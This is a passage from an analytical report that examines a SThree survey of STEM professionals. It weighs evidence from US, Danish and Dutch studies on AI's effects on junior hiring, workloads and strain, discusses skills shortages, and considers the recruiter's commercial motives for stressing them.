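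Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) also reports that the pattern has intensified since the first version of the study.

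Older workers had no comparable shortfall. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, which doesn't suggest that more senior jobs are disappearing.

The gap among young workers came from hiring. The rate at which they left their jobs has fallen since 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. If blocked careers were driving large numbers of young people out of exposed jobs, we would expect a smaller fall in those jobs.

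Brynjolfsson and colleagues also combined the payroll records with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand over whole tasks. There was no such decline in occupations where users mostly have Claude help with work they still do themselves, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there. AI may help the career of an engineer in one of these occupations.

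The size of the gap is uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed in the ADP data, but by only two points in the government's large American Community Survey. The two-point drop could easily be due to chance. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the typical American firm, and small new companies may have hired some of the young people that large ones didn't.

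### Junior hiring at companies that adopt AI

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) measured companies' adoption of AI rather than their exposure to it. The paper's latest version, from May 2026, uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They count a company as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the company's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

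Junior employment at these firms followed the same trend as at other firms until the end of 2022. Within six quarters, it then fell by about 9% relative to other firms, while the trend in senior employment did not change. The fall was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also split the decline into its parts, which bears directly on SThree's 14%:

- **Hiring** fell by about four juniors per firm each quarter, relative to non-adopters.
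- **Departures** of juniors also fell, by about one per firm each quarter.
- **Promotions** out of junior posts rose slightly, by 0.03 percentage points on a quarterly rate of 0.82%.

Juniors at companies that adopted AI became less likely to leave and a little more likely to move up. This is what we would expect at a company that cuts its juniors and keeps its leaders, as in the example above. It also makes blocked promotion a doubtful explanation for departures up to early 2025, at least among juniors in the US. Mid-level employees waiting for a management post could still be stuck without showing up in these figures.

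Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the fall in junior hiring as about 80%, but that is probably misleading. They divide the fall by an average of five junior hires per quarter, which seems to cover all firms, but firms that adopted AI are about four times the average size. If adopters hired in proportion to their size, their junior hiring fell by closer to 20%.

The study also partly tests the view of the 32% who see seniors doing work that juniors used to do. After ChatGPT's release, the tasks most exposed to AI became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior posts but not for senior ones, which suggests that juniors are losing these tasks. The tasks did not clearly become more common in advertisements for senior posts, though an advertisement might not mention that a senior engineer now has to check an AI system's test reports.

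### The Danish results

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares Danish workplaces that encouraged their staff to use chatbots with workplaces that did not. Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI had declined, as in the US, but it had declined equally in both groups. Hiring and departures were also similar, even when employers provided their own chatbots and training.

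This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the lack of junior jobs, but it isn't conclusive. About 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had still used them at work, so the comparison is between more and less AI use. The American study looked for employers advertising for an AI integrator, which is a bigger commitment than encouraging people to use a chatbot. The Danish employment records stop in December 2024, before agents were common. The 11 occupations in the study include software developers and IT support staff, but no laboratory scientists or design engineers.

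Employers might also cut junior hiring because of what they expect AI to do. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest this explains why the American decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have automated much. Companies that have not adopted AI can have the same expectations, which would make the two groups of Danish workplaces look alike. If the expectations prove wrong, junior hiring could recover.

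Humlum and Vestergaard also found that AI may have helped some workers' careers. Chatbot users were more likely than similar non-users to have changed occupation, often to move into IT support or office work. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Their former colleagues might well say they left because of AI, even though their careers had not been blocked.

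### Interest rates, over-hiring and other rival causes

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and companies that want to save money usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. Technology companies had also recruited heavily during the pandemic. Young people could therefore have had more trouble finding work in occupations exposed to AI even if AI had no effect.

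Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the first explanation by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. In the sample for this test, which follows firms from 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell relative to the least exposed by 17.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 17.8 after it. Some of the most rate-sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall. However, the sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how rates affect software or consulting.

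Hosseini and Lichtinger found that AI adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to unexpected interest rate changes between 2015 and 2021. But the increases of 2022 and 2023 were much larger than any in that period.

Over-hiring in technology explains even less. Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result in the payroll data, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly. The companies that adopted AI also had no unusual boom in junior employment beforehand.

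Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap halved to about nine points. Something other than AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates in general. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect. In occupations with few graduates, employment of young people still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

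The gap also began to move before ChatGPT existed. Young people in exposed occupations did relatively well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, which were lost by November 2022, look like a return to normal. AI might explain the other 17, which were lost afterwards.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the fall in junior hiring in the US. On the evidence so far, AI probably accounts for some of it, but nobody can say how much. The dispute matters less to SThree's conclusion than the finding, common to both American studies, that employers are hiring fewer juniors and the juniors they have are not leaving more often.

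### How AI can add to the workload

A heavier workload, by contrast, affects only people who already have jobs. A workload is unsustainable if a person cannot keep up its hours, pace or mental effort for long without harm. AI could make a workload unsustainable even if it saves time on every task.

Suppose an engineer writes ten test reports a week, each taking four hours. With AI, each report takes one hour to draft and an hour and a half to check. One draft in five may be so poor that the engineer has to write the report from scratch.

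| | Hours per report | Hours for 10 reports | Hours for 16 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4.0 | 40 | 64 |
| With AI, all drafts usable | 2.5 | 25 | 40 |
| With AI, one draft in five useless | 3.3 | 33 | 53 |

If the target stays at ten, AI saves the engineer at least seven hours a week. A manager who has seen only the good drafts might reasonably raise the target to 16, and the engineer would then work 53 hours a week. The time spent checking is easy to underestimate because checking produces nothing visible unless it finds a mistake.

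The work can also become harder without taking longer. Suppose the engineer used to spend 24 hours a week on difficult problems and 16 on routine ones. If AI takes over the routine work and more difficult problems fill the gap, the engineer still works 40 hours but spends two-thirds more time on difficult problems. The engineer also loses the mental rest that dull tasks, such as filling in forms, can provide. Skipr's *TNO en RIVM*, which covers research by the Dutch research institute TNO and the country's public health institute, describes this loss of recovery time and the higher expectations that can follow higher output.

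Cuts in junior hiring could add to workloads. A senior engineer with no juniors to delegate to must do the work or check an AI system's attempt at it, so the 32% finding may have as much to do with workloads as with careers. But some teams are overworked because their employer has not replaced people who left for other reasons. AI did not cause that understaffing, even if the remaining staff complain about AI.

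### Evidence on hours and strain

Official records do not show that AI has lengthened the working week. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on the recorded hours of Danish chatbot users, and ruled out an average change of more than 2%, or about 45 minutes in a 37-hour week. But recorded hours can miss unpaid overtime, and they don't measure effort.

The same study does suggest that workers rarely turn saved time into free time. Among chatbot users, 85% said they put time they saved into other tasks. Some of these tasks were new, including reviewing AI output and making sure it complied with the rules. About 17% of users had taken on new tasks where the employer promoted chatbots, compared with about 8% where it did not. Chatbots also created new tasks for some people who had never used one.

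*AI in de praktijk* ("AI in practice"), a 2026 study for TNO by de Geit, Bax and van der Torre, covers four Dutch organisations and draws on 17 interviews held between October 2025 and February 2026. Strain rose most clearly at HelloPrint, an online printing company that uses AI to answer customers' questions and needs about 80% fewer customer service staff than before. The remaining staff handle the difficult questions and correct the AI's mistakes, and they have lost the routine queries that served as "mentale rustmomentjes" (little mental breaks). Their work is also more varied and challenging, so a person could find it both more interesting and more tiring.

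At LINKIT, an IT services company, AI writes the letters that introduce candidates to clients, which saves staff an estimated 15 to 30 minutes per letter. De Geit and colleagues saw no sign of a considerable change in mental strain there, and they argue that pressure can fall if managers don't raise targets to absorb the time saved. They based their judgements about strain largely on how tasks had changed, not on measurements, and none of their four cases involved laboratory scientists or design engineers.

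Supervising several AI tools may be tiring in itself. Werner, in *AI Overuse Can Cause Cognitive Fatigue in Workers*, reports on a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. The researchers found that overseeing too many tools at once can push people past their cognitive limits, which they call "AI brain fry". This fits with programmers' reports of losing concentration when they work with agents.

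A larger TNO study, *De toekomst van werk volgens werknemers en werkgevers* ("The future of work according to employees and employers") by Van der Torre, van Dam and Kampert (2026), covers the years before AI agents, using national surveys up to 2024. The share of Dutch employees who often or always faced high job demands fell from 38% in 2014 to 32% in 2024, while the share with symptoms of burnout rose from 14% to 20%. The rise is weak evidence about AI, because burnout also depends on life outside work and most of the rise has little to do with chatbots, which arrived in late 2022. But it shows that strain can grow even as fewer people report high job demands.

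Among employees who expected their work to change, 34% told TNO they expected it to become mentally heavier over the next five years. Just over 30% of employees expected a change, so the figure represents about one employee in ten. In healthcare, the share was 54%. The question did not mention AI, and healthcare workers have plenty of other reasons to expect a heavier load, so this result may not be connected to the many AI-related departures that German respondents in life sciences and medicine reported.

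Other TNO research is more favourable. IO+'s *GenAI cuts work time by 50%* (2026) reports TNO's conclusion that generative AI can make work more varied and give employees more autonomy if employers introduce it with people in mind. The Dutch evidence suggests that the 13% in SThree's survey are describing a real effect, which depends heavily on what employers do with the time AI saves.

### The pace of introduction

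A useful AI tool can become a burden if an employer replaces it too soon. If learning a new system takes 20 hours and the system then saves an hour a week, users need 20 weeks to recover the time they spent learning it. If their employer replaces it after 15 weeks, each user has lost five hours and has to start learning again.

Dutch workers do not seem to have felt technological change speed up before 2025. Van der Torre and colleagues found that more than a third of employees notice a change in technology at work each year, and that this share did not rise between 2016 and 2024. AI use has spread quickly since. OpenUp's *Living and working with AI* (2026) reports that 77% of Dutch workers used AI in May 2026, up from 40% in mid-2025. The true rise may be smaller, because the figures come from different surveys, the earlier one by the national statistics office and the later one for a company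 that sells mental health support to employers.

In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 76% of British workers said fatigue from too many changes at work had harmed their wellbeing, compared with a global average of 68%. Among the British workers, 57% reported heavier workloads as a result of organisational change. Only 18% of respondents thought organisations managed change well. Deloitte sells advice on managing change, and its questions covered reorganisations of every kind.

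SThree's 37% figure concerns only whether employers stop to consider people's roles. The TNO case studies support the complaint that they don't. In all four organisations, the people developing the AI systems gave little or no thought at the start to how the systems would affect the quality of people's work.

Employees and employers also disagree about how much say staff have. In the 2024 Dutch surveys, 26% of employees said their employer had not involved them in changes at work, but only 4% of employers said they did not involve their staff. The questions differed, and an employer that consulted only a few enthusiastic employees could truthfully say it involved its staff. When TNO asked employees what they needed in order to adapt, the most common answer was time.

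## Whether the people who leave are hard to replace

In SThree's survey, 45% of STEM professionals said their organisation had "struggled to replace specialists who left in the past year".

The 45% of respondents who said their organisation struggled to replace people who left were describing departures for any reason, so they may not be the same respondents as the 16% who saw colleagues leave over transformed work. Even if the 45% included all of the 16%, nearly two-thirds of them (29% of all respondents) would have seen nobody leave over transformed work. Respondents in both groups may also have had different people in mind for each answer, such as a programmer who left over AI and a retired engineer whom nobody could replace.

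People who leave because of AI could be easier or harder to replace than other specialists. If AI agents now write most of a programmer's code, the employer may not need a replacement. But if it wants someone who can do the old job and supervise the agents, it will have fewer candidates. YouGov could have found out by asking why the last specialist left, whether the employer tried to replace them and how long it took.

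The 45% is also a share of respondents, not of vacancies, so someone whose organisation filled 11 posts easily and one with difficulty could truthfully answer that it had struggled. Suppose every vacancy has the same chance of being hard to fill, independently of the others. If each organisation lost 12 specialists in the year, 45% of organisations would have had trouble at least once even if only 5% of vacancies were hard to fill. If each lost three, 18% of vacancies would have to be hard to fill to produce the same result.

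### Five ways to struggle

Economists define a skills shortage as too few qualified people being willing to take the available jobs at the going pay and conditions. The going pay is what other employers offer for the same work, so a company that offers much less and cannot fill a job has not shown that there is a shortage.

Higher pay should eventually end a shortage by attracting more people to the work and leading some employers to manage without the extra workers. This can take years in science and engineering because training is slow. The economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron argued in 1959 that American employers could be short of engineers for a long time if demand kept rising and salaries kept lagging behind it.

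Employers can have trouble replacing people for other reasons. Suppose a German battery company loses an electrochemist, and other employers pay about €80,000 for the same job.

| Cause | What happens at the battery company | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Skills shortage | It offers €80,000, but 30 companies are competing for 20 electrochemists | More trained electrochemists, or fewer jobs for them |
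| Low pay offer | It offers €65,000, and every good candidate goes elsewhere | Offering the going rate |
| Slow hiring | Five good people apply, but approval takes four months and all five accept other jobs | Deciding faster |
| Hiring freeze | The finance director refuses to fill the post | Lifting the freeze |
| Mismatch of skills | Forty unemployed chemists apply, but all of them worked in oil refining | Retraining one of them |

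A colleague who has covered for the electrochemist for half a year might well say "we struggled" in all five cases. Most STEM professionals don't handle recruitment, so a post left empty by a hiring freeze looks to them much like one that nobody wants, even though the company isn't struggling to fill it, because it isn't trying.

The mismatch is the hardest case to classify. The country has plenty of chemists but may be short of electrochemists, so whether it counts as a shortage depends on how narrowly we define the occupation. In a true shortage, the company could still hire an electrochemist by offering €95,000, but probably from another employer, which would then have the same problem.

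### Official measures of shortages

Government statistics can separate some of these causes. Britain's Employer Skills Survey, which covers employers rather than their staff, counts a post as a "skill-shortage vacancy" only if it is hard to fill because applicants lack the right skills, qualifications or experience. These made up 27% of vacancies in 2024, down from 36% in 2022. Germany's Federal Employment Agency assesses occupations for shortages using six indicators, including how long posts stay vacant, the number of jobseekers per vacancy and how fast pay is rising. It found shortages in 163 occupations in 2024, 20 fewer than the year before.

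Shortages were therefore easing in both countries before SThree's survey, though they were still common. Both measures cover the whole labour market, and the 2024 data are too early to show how AI agents have affected demand.

The American figures are more recent but less informative, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts job openings by industry and does not record why they stay open. In October 2026, professional and business openings rose but the overall hiring rate did not. Employers may have found posts harder to fill, or they may have been advertising without much urgency.

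KPMG and REC's *UK Report on Jobs September 2026* (2026), a monthly survey of recruiters by an accountancy firm and the recruiters' trade body, provides the latest British evidence. It found that permanent appointments rose in August for the first time since September 2022, but only marginally. Temporary work grew faster, partly because employers preferred short-term staff. Starting salaries also rose solidly, as we would expect if candidates were scarce, but starting pay can rise for other reasons, such as inflation, and the figures cover every kind of job.

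### Demand in the five countries

SThree's own accounts offer a more direct, if imperfect, guide to demand for STEM specialists, because they cover the same five countries as the survey. The main figure is net fees, which is roughly what clients pay SThree minus what it pays the contractors it supplies. SThree's *FY26 Half Year Trading Update* (2026) gives these figures for the six months to 31 May 2026, with changes adjusted for exchange rates:

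| Country | Net fees | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | £42.3 million | −14% |
| US | £41.8 million | +12% |
| Netherlands | £22.5 million | −24% |
| UK | £11.6 million | −19% |
| Japan | £6.7 million | +36% |
| All countries, including others | £147.7 million | −7% |

In Germany, where technology is its largest field, SThree blamed "soft demand for Technology roles". Across all countries, its fees fell by 14% in technology, 8% in life sciences and 1% in engineering.

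Falling fees don't always mean that employers want fewer people. SThree had cut its sales staff by around 15%, so it may have lost business to competitors. A severe shortage of workers can also reduce a recruiter's fees, because it can't find enough people to place. But SThree itself pointed to weak demand, and its competitors' fees fell too. *SThree's net fees fall as Europe reins in recruitment* (Beura and Aripaka, 2026) reported that Hays, Robert Walters and PageGroup had also announced declines, and that European companies were hiring less because of weak growth and a push to save money with AI.

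Hiring freezes may explain some of the British answers. Norman (2026), in *Specialist tech recruiter sees hiring slump across UK and Europe*, described companies there pausing recruitment, and in some cases cutting staff, as costs rose. Such an employer could easily leave a specialist's post empty for a year, even if many people wanted the job.

SThree has not published a country breakdown of the 45% figure, which would help test whether shortages explain most of the answers. If they do, American and Japanese respondents should report more difficulty than Dutch ones, because demand has grown in the US and Japan and fallen in the Netherlands. If Dutch respondents report just as much difficulty, hiring freezes and slow decisions become more likely explanations.

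### Which specialists AI makes scarcer

AI increases demand for some specialists and reduces it for others. The clearest drop is in German software development, where SThree's fees suffered from lower demand for developers "as companies move towards AI", according to Reuters' *Recruiter SThree's half-year profit plunges as AI, war weigh on hiring*. An employer replacing an ordinary programmer in Germany therefore probably had more candidates to choose from than a few years earlier.

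People who can introduce AI into a business are in a much stronger position. Stanciuc (2026), in *Recruiters chase specialised AI roles as their own jobs come under threat*, cites the Dutch staffing company Randstad's finding that demand for "AI solutions leads" had risen by 226%. The job barely existed a few years ago, so a large percentage increase may still mean few vacancies. But few experienced people are available, so even a modest number of vacancies could be hard to fill.

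PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* divides advertised jobs by which part of the work AI takes over. In 22% of them, AI does the basic work and leaves people the expert tasks, and PwC finds that these jobs are "thriving". In another 52%, AI takes on the complex work, and these jobs are falling behind. Autor and Thompson, by contrast, expect the first kind of job to employ fewer people. A rise in advertisements doesn't show whether employment in these jobs is rising or falling, because employers may advertise a post repeatedly when they can't fill it.

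PwC also found that the skills employers want are changing twice as fast in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so a person who was fully qualified two years ago may not meet the new requirements. Employers may be causing some of the hiring difficulty themselves. Junior jobs with high AI exposure are seven times as likely as those with the least exposure to require traditionally senior skills, such as leadership and strategic thinking, and beginners with those skills may be hard to find in any labour market.

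### How hiring can be weak while specialists are scarce

Hiring can be weak overall while specialists in some fields are scarce. Suppose employers in one region advertised 1,000 jobs for programmers and 100 for power engineers last year, and 600 and 120 this year. Total vacancies have fallen by about a third. If 900 programmers and 80 power engineers are looking for work, there are more candidates than jobs overall, but employers still can't fill 40 of the power engineering jobs.

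SThree's results show a milder version of this. Its fees from the energy industry rose 8% in the same half-year that its technology fees fell 14%.

Specialists can also become scarce because fewer of them are willing to change jobs. Suppose a country has 5,000 toxicologists. In a good year, 10% are willing to change jobs at the going pay, so employers have 500 candidates for 450 vacancies. In a bad year, vacancies fall to 350, but only 6% are willing to move, which leaves 300 candidates. Employers are now 50 people short, even though they have fewer vacancies and the number of toxicologists hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened in 2026. Reuters reported that the war in Iran had made employers delay recruitment and candidates wary of changing jobs, and surveys of "job hugging" also suggest that many people are staying in their jobs.

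But if specialists are hard to replace because so few want to move, SThree's other claim, that large numbers of them are quitting over AI, is unlikely to be true. An engineer who resigns to join another STEM employer also fills one vacancy while creating another. Departures make a field-wide shortage worse only if people retire, change profession or move to a job that would not otherwise have needed filling. SThree has published no figures on where the leavers went.

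The evidence on pay suggests that any shortage is limited to particular fields. A general shortage of STEM specialists should push up their pay, but Azar and colleagues found that starting wages had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include programming. So the 45% probably combines real shortages in a few fields with slow hiring, tight budgets and vacancies that employers did not intend to fill.

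### What SThree stands to gain

SThree earns its fees by placing specialists, so it benefits if employers believe that their experts are leaving and are hard to replace. The release comes close to a sales pitch when SThree's chief executive, Timo Lehne, describes the departures as an opportunity for employers and adds that the company is tracking the market to help them see "where the best skills can be sourced next".

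SThree would benefit from the business because its profit has been falling. Its *FY26 Half Year Results* (2026) reports that profit before tax fell to £2.7 million in the six months to 31 May, from £10.1 million a year earlier. Much of the fall came from £6.4 million of one-off costs, mostly for a cost-cutting programme. Without them, profit would have been £9.1 million, about 10% lower than the year before if that period had no similar costs. Profit had already fallen from £67.6 million to £25.5 million in the previous financial year, according to AJ Bell's *SThree enters 2026 with 'cautious optimism' after challenging 2025* (2026).

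SThree's business was improving by the time YouGov was collecting answers. Investing.com's *SThree (STEMS) Earnings Dates & Reports* (2026) says that in the next quarter net fees fell by only 2% and life sciences grew for the first time in four years. SThree raised its profit forecast for the year from £10 million to at least £12 million, partly because of one-off benefits. Its largest life sciences market is the US, so growth in that field doesn't necessarily support the answers of German life sciences respondents, who reported the most AI-related departures.

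SThree described demand differently to investors and to journalists. In June it told investors that business was growing strongly in the US and Japan but that demand for technology staff had fallen in its other main markets. In October's press release, Lehne said that competition for specialist STEM skills was "already intense". Both accounts can be true of different specialists, but a listed company can get into serious trouble for misleading investors, so the June account is probably the better guide to overall demand.

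Recruiters in general have a growing reason to emphasise scarcity. Stanciuc explains that AI has made sifting CVs cheap, so staffing companies are concentrating on hard-to-fill specialised posts. The Global Recruiter reported that SThree's 2025 survey also featured skills shortages and staff poaching, both problems that a specialist recruiter can offer to solve.

SThree was also a possible takeover target when it released the survey. The next day, SThree's *Extension of PUSU Deadline* (2026) gave the potential buyer, Circle8, four more weeks to decide whether to bid. The talks ended in November because Circle8 could not offer enough certainty about its financing, according to SThree's *Termination of Discussions*. There is no sign that the possible takeover affected the survey. YouGov finished collecting answers on 1 September, eight days before SThree announced the approach.

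SThree's interest is a poor reason to doubt the percentages, because YouGov did the fieldwork and has a reputation to protect and many other clients. A sponsor has much more influence over which questions to ask and which answers to promote. All six of the five-country figures in the release describe problems, while the German results from the same survey include many respondents who felt curious about AI and said it had made their teams more productive. Those answers reached dpa, so SThree does not seem to have been hiding them. It also published the finding that 37% think employers are introducing technology too quickly, which is unflattering to the companies that pay its fees.
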